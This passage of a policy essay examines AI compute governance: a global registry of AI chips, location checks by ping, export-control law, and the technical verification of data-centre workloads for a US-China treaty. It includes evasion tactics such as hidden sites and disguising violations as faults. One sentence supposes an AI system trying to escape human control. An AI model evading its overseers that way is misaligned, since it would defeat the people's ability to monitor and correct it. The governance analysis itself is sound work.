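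Marsh recommends that the executive branch use powers it already has. The government could set up a reserve of AI specialists under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it mobilise industry for national defence. It could also appoint experts directly, borrow staff from universities and non-profits, and create a civilian advisory board. He would send the new people first to the White House and the Commerce Department, especially CAISI and the bureau that runs export controls. Sending them to Commerce looks even better since the letter to Anthropic, because a few engineers in the export control bureau could have told their superiors what a ban on foreign users would do.

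Marsh lists several ways this could go wrong. Federal salaries are low even under special hiring rules, so he suggests borrowing people whose employers keep paying most of their wages. That would bring in experts quickly, but the regulator could end up relying on staff paid by the industry unless the government borrowed only from universities and non-profits. An administration might hire only people who share its politics, and would then get poor advice. Experienced researchers are used to working independently and may not apply for jobs under managers who know little about AI. Some of the people most eager to advise on AI strategy want power for themselves, or do not believe superintelligence is possible and so propose bad policies.

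He also admits that more expertise could make bad regulation more likely, or help the president take control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor risk, because he thinks American institutions are fairly resistant to a coup and that company leaders acting in secret are the greater danger. The risk looks more serious after June 2026, because an administration that can force a company to withdraw its best models without published criteria could do more damage with skilled staff choosing its targets. This risk is a reason to build up Congress's expertise at the same time, so that someone outside the executive branch can understand what it is doing and object.

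## A registry of AI chips

Experts in Congress or the Commerce Department would soon want to know how many AI chips exist, where they are and who owns them. Nobody has published a complete list. Marsh recommends that the US government start one now: a chip registry, or database of every AI chip above a set performance. Besides helping to catch smugglers, a registry could support an agreement between countries to limit AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying such agreements, and seven of them include a registry. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work.)

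Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without leaving a physical trace, but an AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and comes from one of very few factories. A handful of companies design these chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Most of the chips go to large data centres, which are hard to hide.

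### The known stock

The closest thing to a public registry is a set of estimates by Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten use. The estimates cover 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the chips, or roughly three million, but it looked only for the largest sites.

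The figures for China are the least certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* called the country's total an unanswered question in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, so American export records alone could miss a third of what a treaty would need to cover there.

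### Building the registry

A government could assemble a registry in five steps, each of which would fill gaps left by the others.

1. Chip factories and sellers hand over their records. These show how many chips exist and who first bought them, but the buyer may be a front. Huawei allegedly got more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.
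2. Owners declare where their chips are and report when they move, resell or scrap them.
3. Location checks test whether the declared chips are where their owners say.
4. Satellite images and electricity records reveal large data centres that nobody has declared.
5. The United States compares its registry with a Chinese one.

Marsh would begin with the intelligence agencies, because they can look for data centres without anyone's cooperation.

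A location check works by timing a signal. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known address sends the chip a message, or "ping", and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, could not answer in less than 25 milliseconds. Satellite navigation would be less useful, because its signals do not get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake.

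A slow reply proves little, since a congested network also causes delays. If a smuggler disconnects a chip, officials learn that something may be wrong but not where the chip went. Someone who extracted the chip's secret identifying key could answer from another computer in Singapore. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, found that pings backed by physical inspections would be the best method available, but that its shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET proposes that an independent organisation run the servers, so that chip companies do not check their own sales.

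Satellites are good at finding big data centres but not small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the main clue is the cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A large water-cooling plant, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
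| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they do not publish their results.

A Chinese registry would make the American one much more reliable. The two governments could exchange lists at the same moment, so that neither could tailor its list to what the other already knew. Suppose the United States had independently found 200 Chinese data centres of equal size, and all of them appeared on China's list. If they were a random sample, the United States could be 95% confident that the list was at least 98.5% complete, because a less complete list would have less than a 5% chance of including them all (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The real confidence would be lower because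 the sample would not be random. A government that wanted to cheat would hide its chips in the small buildings that satellites miss. The United States would need tips from employees and inspections of suspicious buildings to regain some of that confidence.

### Legal powers and the Chip Security Act

Marsh suggests using Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies, for chips inside the United States. The Biden administration relied on the same law for the reporting rule it proposed in 2024, which would have covered large computing clusters as well as models. Section 705 would not reach a foreign company with no American business, so the government depends mainly on export rules for chips abroad.

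The government tightened those rules on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that overseas data centres and chip exporters must now find out whether anyone in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the Commerce Department thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere.

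Ownership can be hard to establish. Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, imported $4.6 billion of it between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that the company had a web of owners who might have ties to China. A registry that recorded only the name on the invoice would have missed those possible ties.

Location checks have been discussed for longer. The Trump administration's AI plan recommended exploring them in July 2025, though the method and cost were still undecided (TimesLIVE, *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips*, 2025). The bipartisan Chip Security Act would require them for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Legis1. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026),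 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sold abroad.

The department would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies and pings as the options. If officials accepted statements alone, they would have no way to check whether they were true. Inspections could also fall short, because the text asks only for "periodic" ones, and Rehman points out that an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspector arrives.

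The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters' questions about his account. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 25 H100s. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Inspectors' salaries may explain part of the difference.

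The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the defence bill includes the act and two other measures that restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days. If the president signs it in December and the final version keeps the committee's deadline, the checks could be compulsory by the end of 2027.

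The Chip Security Act would still produce only part of a registry, because it covers American chips abroad but not those in the United States or those that Chinese companies make for themselves. A treaty would have to cover all of them, since China would want to count American chips as carefully as the United States counted Chinese ones.

### What the missing chips could do

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the group thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and the governments could use customer records to find many of the others.

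If one country had five million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 75,000. OpenAI used about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, so the hidden chips could train three such models at once. They could also fit in eight buildings, each just below the size that satellites reliably detect.

But training runs have grown, and CSIS cites estimates that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030. A run that takes one million chips three months would take 75,000 similar chips 40 months. Splitting those 75,000 chips among eight buildings would slow the run further, because chips exchange data constantly during training. Alexander notes that the largest successful run on scattered chips has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

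The cheating country could instead wait for better training methods. If these cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a run that began after one year would take about 13 months, and one that began after two years would take less than five months. By then the models that the treaty allowed would probably have improved too. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculates that a country with 1.5% of its chips hidden would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate covers far more work than copying one known model, because a secret project would also have to run many experiments to overtake everyone else. The group's estimate depends on how quickly training methods improve, which is hard to predict.

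### Why delay makes counting harder

As the stock of chips grows, the same missing percentage amounts to more chips. If the stock grew from five million to ten million, 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. To keep the number of missing chips at 75,000, investigators would have to find 99.25% of the stock.

China is also making more of its own chips. American officials can ask Nvidia whom it sold to and press TSMC for its production figures, but they cannot demand records from a Chinese factory. As such factories supply more of China's stock, the United States must rely more on declarations and spies. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a registry will eventually have to cover sites that look like ordinary buildings in satellite images.

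Starting a registry early would help even if it did nothing to find old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators who followed every available lead might still fail to account for about a million of today's 20.2 million chips, or 5%. If factories recorded every new chip from now on and the world stock grew to 80 million, the missing million would be only 1.25% of it. Those chips would also be slow by then, and some would have failed. If nobody kept records during that growth and 5% of chips were still unaccounted for, four million would be missing.

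### Export controls and a later deal

The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China to keep its lead in AI. Marsh, who wants a treaty, does not know whether the restrictions make one more or less likely.

The United States could use some of a larger lead for safety work without falling behind, and China might want a treaty more if it expected to lose the race. But the United States might want a treaty less if it expected to win. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to each country, and racing is worth 4 to the United States and 3 to China, so both prefer the deal. If export controls change the value of racing to 5 for the United States and 1 for China, both still prefer the deal, and China has more reason to make concessions. If the controls instead raise the American value to 7, the United States will refuse the deal. Marsh therefore thinks the controls could help if China were the reluctant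 side, but could prevent an agreement if both countries already wanted one about equally.

Chip controls also have a mixed effect on a registry. They keep some hardware out of China, which leaves fewer chips to count there, but they encourage smuggling and give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips. Smuggled and Chinese-made chips can't be tracked through American records. Legal sales would make more of the chips in China traceable, but would also give China more compute.

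Marsh views controls on chipmaking machines somewhat more favorably, because they slow down China's own chip industry instead of protecting it from foreign competition. They might still backfire by pushing China to develop its own machines. He would prefer to combine them with looser limits on chips whose location can be verified. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar incentive for sales to allied and neutral countries. It excludes China because rebuilding.tech expects the Chinese government to get around the checks. The proposal would improve the records of American chips outside China, but it would give China no reason to cooperate.

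In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill aimed only at smugglers. It would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their tips, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). Payments like these could also help find hidden data centres, since the people who install and maintain the chips could report them.

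### The surveillance objection

After Plan A appeared in July 2026, critics said its rules on chips would amount to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already controls addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. He admits that this causes a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but says that a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and that the controls have not created a panopticon. He expects Plan A's rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

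Nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could gather in secret. Alexander also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers. He does not remember any of Plan A's critics objecting.

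His reply is persuasive about private citizens but weaker about companies and universities, which would own most of the registered chips and could suffer if a president misused the list. The registry might also expand to smaller owners as dangerous AI came to require less compute. One treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which cost about $640,000 in total, an amount a university department could afford.

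A registry by itself is much milder than Plan A, which would eventually let either the United States or China shut down the chips in any registered data centre. The Chip Security Act explicitly does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Congress could protect owners further by limiting the registry to locations and ownership, keeping a log of every search, and requiring a court order before officials could use the data for anything except export controls or a treaty.

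### What a registry does not cover

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: preventing countries from acquiring chips outside the system, detecting chips that are already hidden, and preventing monitored chips from "escaping", which means being used for forbidden work.

A registry helps most with tracking the acquisition of chips, because few factories make advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a listed data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspections. This would remain practical even if a treaty had to cover small groups of chips, because a factory for advanced chips would be much harder to hide than the chips.

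Detection is the task most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country making a serious effort could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. However, if every new chip went into the registry, investigators would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty began.

A registry cannot show whether a chip is training a model that a treaty forbids, even if the chip is at its declared address, belongs to its declared owner and answers every ping on time.

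## Checking what data centres are used for

An acceptable method of checking a data centre has to let inspectors answer a few agreed questions, such as whether it trained a new model last month, while revealing almost nothing else. Letting foreign inspectors read everything on the servers would also show what the chips are doing, but no company or government would agree to it. The servers hold customers' private conversations, the models' training code and their weights, and an inspector who copied the weights would have a copy of the model.

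Researchers call the side that owns the chips the prover and the side that checks them the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task into four questions:

1. Did the prover really use the models, data and code that it declared?
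2. Do those models, data and code comply with the agreement?
3. Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did?
4. Does the prover have data centres that it has not declared?

A chip registry helps with the fourth question. The other three require information from inside the building.

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), governments can verify, "today or in the near future", how much compute a country has and how it divides that compute between training and inference. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

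### Six approaches

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They identified six approaches, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Approach | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a tamper-resistant log of its own work | Some features are already common, but not secure enough for rival states | Neither side trusts the other's chip suppliers |
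| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that chips exchange, and computers compare it with the declared work | Parts exist; nobody has tested a full system against a determined state | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips worked, and computers check whether the declared work explains it | Unsolved technical problems | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
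| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Ready to start | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence gathering | Each country spies on the other's AI projects | Already possible without an agreement | Hard to show the evidence to anyone else |

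Using several approaches together is safer than relying on one. If three independent approaches each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But the six approaches are not completely independent. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if only a few loyal people know about the violation, and taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse the evidence.

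Chips with better built-in monitoring might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the Oxford report estimates that new chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. And nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Much of the current engineering therefore focuses on devices that operators can add to existing data centres.

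### How one design works

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published his design as a working draft, partly so that engineers would find its mistakes. It assumes the worst case, in which two hostile governments each work with all their own companies and are as good at hacking as anyone in the world.

Suppose a customer in Shanghai asks a Chinese company's model to summarise a contract, and the United States is the verifier.

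1. The request reaches the servers through a fibre-optic cable, and the summary leaves the same way. A network tap, which copies traffic without reading its meaning, picks up both along with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap converts each batch of data into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the contract would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contract.
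3. Both governments receive and store the hashes. The Chinese side also calculates them from its own copy of the data, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
4. The company keeps the original data and a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each piece of work.
5. Some time later, American officials pick hashes at random, including one from the contract request. The company must load the matching data into a sealed set of computers in the same building.
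6. These computers hash the data again. If the result differs from the stored hash, or the data is missing, the company has failed the check. If it matches, they run the model again on the same request and compare the new summary with the recorded one.
7. Software checks whether the work was training or inference, whether the model was on an approved list and whether the agreement allowed that use.
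8. The computers release a result in a format that both governments agreed in advance. If they found no problem, it might consist only of the hashes they checked.

No American official reads the contract, and the data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The company cannot invent a harmless record afterwards, because the American government already has the hashes of the real record.

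Neither government has to trust the other's computers. The sealed area contains at least three small clusters from different suppliers, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All the clusters receive the same data, and no result leaves the area unless their outputs match. A mismatch triggers an investigation.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The only parts of the tap that both the prover (the side being checked) and the verifier must be able to inspect are simple optical ones. One example is a fibre splitter, which sends a copy of a signal down a second cable. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so an engineer can check it under a microscope. The prover puts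 a splitter on the tap's output so that it can see everything the verifier receives.

Re-running a large model requires fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to be sure they contain no sabotage. Cankaya's solution is to have a much simpler device give the fast chip the inputs but not the answer the company recorded. The simple device then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged chip could not fake a match because it would not have access to the recorded answer.

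The comparison works only if repeating a computation gives exactly the same answer, and on AI chips it often does not. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A chip may add millions of numbers in an order that depends on how many requests it is processing at once. Cankaya proposes that operators record the number of requests, the hardware, the software versions and how they divided the work among chips. He has reproduced a small open model's output exactly with this method.

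One reader of the draft objected that exact repetition would force operators to freeze all their software or keep re-testing it. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal for inference, and that DeepSeek's inference code is fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it, so a verifier cannot easily re-run one step in isolation.

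### The inference-only retrofit

An inference-only retrofit is equipment that operators add to an existing data centre to show that it runs approved models and trains no new ones. Under Cankaya's design, each sampled answer must exactly match what an approved model would produce from the recorded request. If a company secretly trained the model further, its weights would change, and its answers usually would too.

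Inference is a good place to start because it needs so little communication with the outside. In Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the example is a group of 256 Nvidia chips worth about $10 million. Such a group produces about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once the software has packaged it for sending, so the traffic is

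385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second

An ordinary network card can handle about ten times as much. Training is harder to monitor, because the chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data with each other inside the building. A verifier would need either to monitor the traffic entering and leaving the whole training cluster or to tap the links between chips as well.

A cruder method based on the same difference is to remove or restrict the internal links. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* compares several options and judges that governments could securely remove the links with a year of lead time, or limit them to 100 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending one copy of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about two and a half years, and ordinary training requires chips to exchange updates of roughly that size repeatedly. Training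 methods that communicate less would be slowed less, so a speed limit would slow training but might not stop it. According to the same comparison, re-running outputs would probably also be ready within a year. Regularly wiping the servers' memory to erase any half-trained model might not be practical at all.

Training and inference overlap, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt practice problems, and producing those attempts is inference. An inference-only data centre could also run an approved model that does AI research, so an agreement would need separate limits on that research.

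### How many samples are enough

Random sampling keeps the cost down, because a government that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time. If the verifier re-runs a share s of all workloads, each forbidden workload escapes with probability 1 − s. The chance of catching at least one of k forbidden workloads is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s at 0.1%, or one workload in a thousand, the chances are as follows.

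| Forbidden workloads (k) | Chance of detecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A government that ran 100 forbidden workloads a day would have a good chance of going undetected on the first day, but a 95% chance of being caught within a month.

These figures assume that the verifier chooses at random and that every check of a forbidden workload exposes it. If a check works only half the time, s is effectively halved. The chance of detecting at least one of 3,000 forbidden workloads then falls to 78%, and there would have to be about 6,000 forbidden workloads for the chance to return to 95%.

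The number of checks does not have to grow with the data centre. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of revealing a violation that makes up 0.1% of all workloads. In his example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million requests. If all requests are about the same size, that is the work of 200 chips, far fewer than the 25,000 or so that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

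Sampling is therefore well suited to checking limits on training, which takes a great deal of computing, but poorly suited to preventing rare but dangerous uses. One conversation about how to make a pathogen might do serious harm, and a verifier that re-ran one workload in a thousand would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The developer's own safeguards and monitoring would have to deal with that danger.

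Sampling might also make zero-knowledge proofs practical. These cryptographic proofs show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data, so the verifier would not need any computers in the sealed area. They are very slow to produce. One chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. But if the operator set aside 100 of the 200,000 chips, those chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for a 95% chance of exposing any violation that affects more than 0.028% of requests. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. He treats the method as a second option in case the technology matures.

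### Cheating or malfunction

Detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating. Cankaya uses a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which a government that wants to cheat secretly will be deterred if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose a government would gain 10 from a secret training run and lose 12 if caught. With a 95% chance of detection, its expected loss would be 11.4, so it would be better off not cheating. But if it could pass off half of all detections as technical faults, its expected loss would fall to 5.7, making the run worthwhile.

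Faults will occur, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory and screening software can misclassify an unusual case. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of acting on ambiguous evidence.

The rate of false alarms determines how serious this problem is. If the verifier re-ran a million workloads a day and one in 100,000 failed by accident, there would be about 3,650 false alarms a year. That total would typically vary by about 60 in either direction by chance, so 20 real violations would be impossible to notice in it. If engineers reduced accidental failures to one in 100 million, there would be about four false alarms a year, and 20 violations would stand out.

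Cankaya therefore wants engineers to test the system until they know its usual faults and their causes. He also wants both governments to agree beforehand on steps for deciding whether a failed check was due to error or cheating. They might first repeat the check on other machines, then examine the data recorded just before and after, and finally inspect the server. The verifier could also make its equipment fail deliberately, since even the fact that a check failed can reveal a little information. The two sides would need to agree on how many faults would trigger an investigation of the equipment.

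Two readers of the draft worried about false alarms from the software that would judge whether a company had used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. One of them called telling cheating from error the least-specified part of the proposal. Whether a use is forbidden is often debatable, and frequent false alarms would teach the verifier to ignore genuine alarms. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is much simpler, because it only requires comparing the model's weights with those on the list. A first agreement would be easier to enforce if it specified which models a data centre may run and left the regulation of their use to national law.

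Deterrence also assumes that a government is making the decision. One reader pointed out that an AI system trying to escape human control might not care about being caught later, so this equipment is no substitute for monitoring the models themselves.

### Cost and time

Network taps are an established technology, which is one reason the cost estimates are low. Stock exchanges use them to keep records for regulators, and the German exchange installed 60 devices in Frankfurt for that purpose.

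| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | Share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on links to the outside world | Cankaya | About 0.01% |
| Taps on links to data storage | Cankaya | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Taps on optical links between chips | Cankaya | 0.2 to 1.5% |
| Verification hardware in each new data centre | Kokotajlo | 0.1 to 1% |

Kokotajlo's estimate comes from the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised.

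For Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built for about $9.3 billion, Cankaya estimates that the outside taps would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. All three kinds of tap together would cost roughly $50 million to $190 million, excluding the sealed computers, guards, inspectors and any slowdown in the data centre's normal work. Cankaya thinks companies and governments would accept a total below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Even if the real cost were several times his estimate for the taps, it would probably stay below 10%.

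Time is a bigger constraint than money. The Oxford report suggests that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, but says nobody knows how long this would take at full scale. Cankaya expects taps on copper cables, which connect chips over short distances, to need at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. The most concrete schedule is one company's plan to spend 18 months testing equipment on just 16 chips. A well-tested prototype is therefore probably one to two years away, and installation in large data centres would take longer.

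### What engineers have built

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a plan to fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will continue their normal work. The equipment is supposed to show where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

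The institute is in charge of attacking the system. It writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid, and both have agreed to publish the results, including failures. Lucid's targets include detecting unauthorised movement of the chips and estimating from electricity use how much computing they did, to within 10%. That would be a useful start, but in a data centre with 200,000 chips, 10% is equivalent to the work of 20,000 chips, so power readings would have to be combined with other kinds of evidence.

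Lucid acknowledges that its project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips, and Lucid expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and proving that workers have installed each one correctly.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system closer to Cankaya's. According to the firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the pilot combines network taps with the re-running of sampled work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm is also working on power analysis and memory wiping. Programmers without a data centre can contribute to projects such as *Fides*, an open-source test version of an inference-only tap, written entirely in software.

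*Fides* reports that Amodo's assessment of progress across the field rated only four of 17 engineering tasks as active. According to Lucid's summary of the assessment, the methods for re-running AI work have advanced considerably, but the security of the computers that would do it, the installation of taps and the physical guarding of sites are behind schedule. Nobody had begun attacking the re-running systems to find their weaknesses.

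Neither Lucid's nor Amodo's announcement includes a budget. Baker and colleagues suggest that testing institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could pay for such work. A leading developer could help at least as much by lending a small part of a working data centre, since some problems appear only with thousands of chips and cannot be found on two research servers.

### Steps that would lower the cost later

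Some preparations cost almost nothing if companies and governments make them before building data centres. The Oxford report advises governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that they can admit foreign inspectors without exposing anything else. Moving a data centre after signing an agreement would be far more expensive.

Passive taps work on single-mode fibre, which carries light along one path, but they are impractical on cheaper multimode fibre, so existing multimode links would need new equipment. The industry is already switching to single-mode fibre for other reasons. Operators could also keep the network that handles customers' requests physically separate from the one that connects the chips, which would leave fewer routes to monitor.

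Monitoring is also getting harder because chip companies are connecting more chips with copper inside each rack, from 72 in one current Nvidia system to a planned 576. Optical taps cannot pick up data that never leaves the copper, and adding a tap to copper requires the manufacturer's help. Each new generation designed without a connection point for taps will leave more of the traffic unmonitored, so it would be easier to ask manufacturers to include one now.

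The Oxford report also recommends open research, in which anyone can inspect the designs and earn a reward for finding a flaw. It proposes studying data centres built into shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. It also recommends planning a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together and use to analyse each other's evidence.

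A neutral site would require fewer sealed rooms than Cankaya's design, which puts one in every monitored data centre. But confidential data would have to travel there, and a single break-in could expose many companies' secrets. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests a simpler use for a shared site. Governments could put the chips themselves in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each chip to run a fixed model. That would avoid most of the cryptography and might suit a small number of chips, but not the millions already in use, which the two countries are unlikely to move to Greenland.

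### Remaining obstacles

Even perfect verification equipment would reveal nothing about a data centre where it isn't installed. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared chips, so this kind of verification depends on a good registry.

A rule can also be wrong even if compliance with it is verified. Equipment might prove that a company trained a model with less compute than the limit, but as Baker and colleagues point out, someone still has to show that models below the limit are safe. Cankaya's broad records would help because the two governments could use them to check past work against a new rule.

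Keeping these records is also dangerous, because companies would have to store customers' conversations for much longer than they otherwise might, and a government could demand them for other purposes. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to very large amounts of compute. If the equipment could also shut chips down, they would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

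Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that being able to check an agreement does not make it politically possible. American data centres belong to private companies, Congress controls the money, and owners who do not want foreign devices in their buildings can sue. Working monitoring equipment would give Congress and the courts something specific to judge, though it would not remove these obstacles. A company could make it easier to judge by hosting a trial in which American inspectors play the part of the foreign government. This would not require a treaty or a new law.

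## The treaty proposals this groundwork would serve

Two governments with working equipment could check an agreement about their data centres, but they would still have to decide what to agree on. Two groups have written detailed proposals. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow AI development for about a decade and do the research in public. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a halt that could last for decades.

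### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 and calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not stepped in.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the full version of the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised:

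1. Buy time. Governments forbid companies to let AI automate AI research at full speed, so capabilities grow at roughly the pace of the past two decades.
2. Open the research. Companies publish activity logs from the data centres that train frontier models. Customers' conversations stay private, and the weights stay secret so that criminals can't strip out a model's safeguards.
3. Spread AI widely. Slower progress and published methods let companies in several countries catch up, so nobody has far better AI than everyone else.
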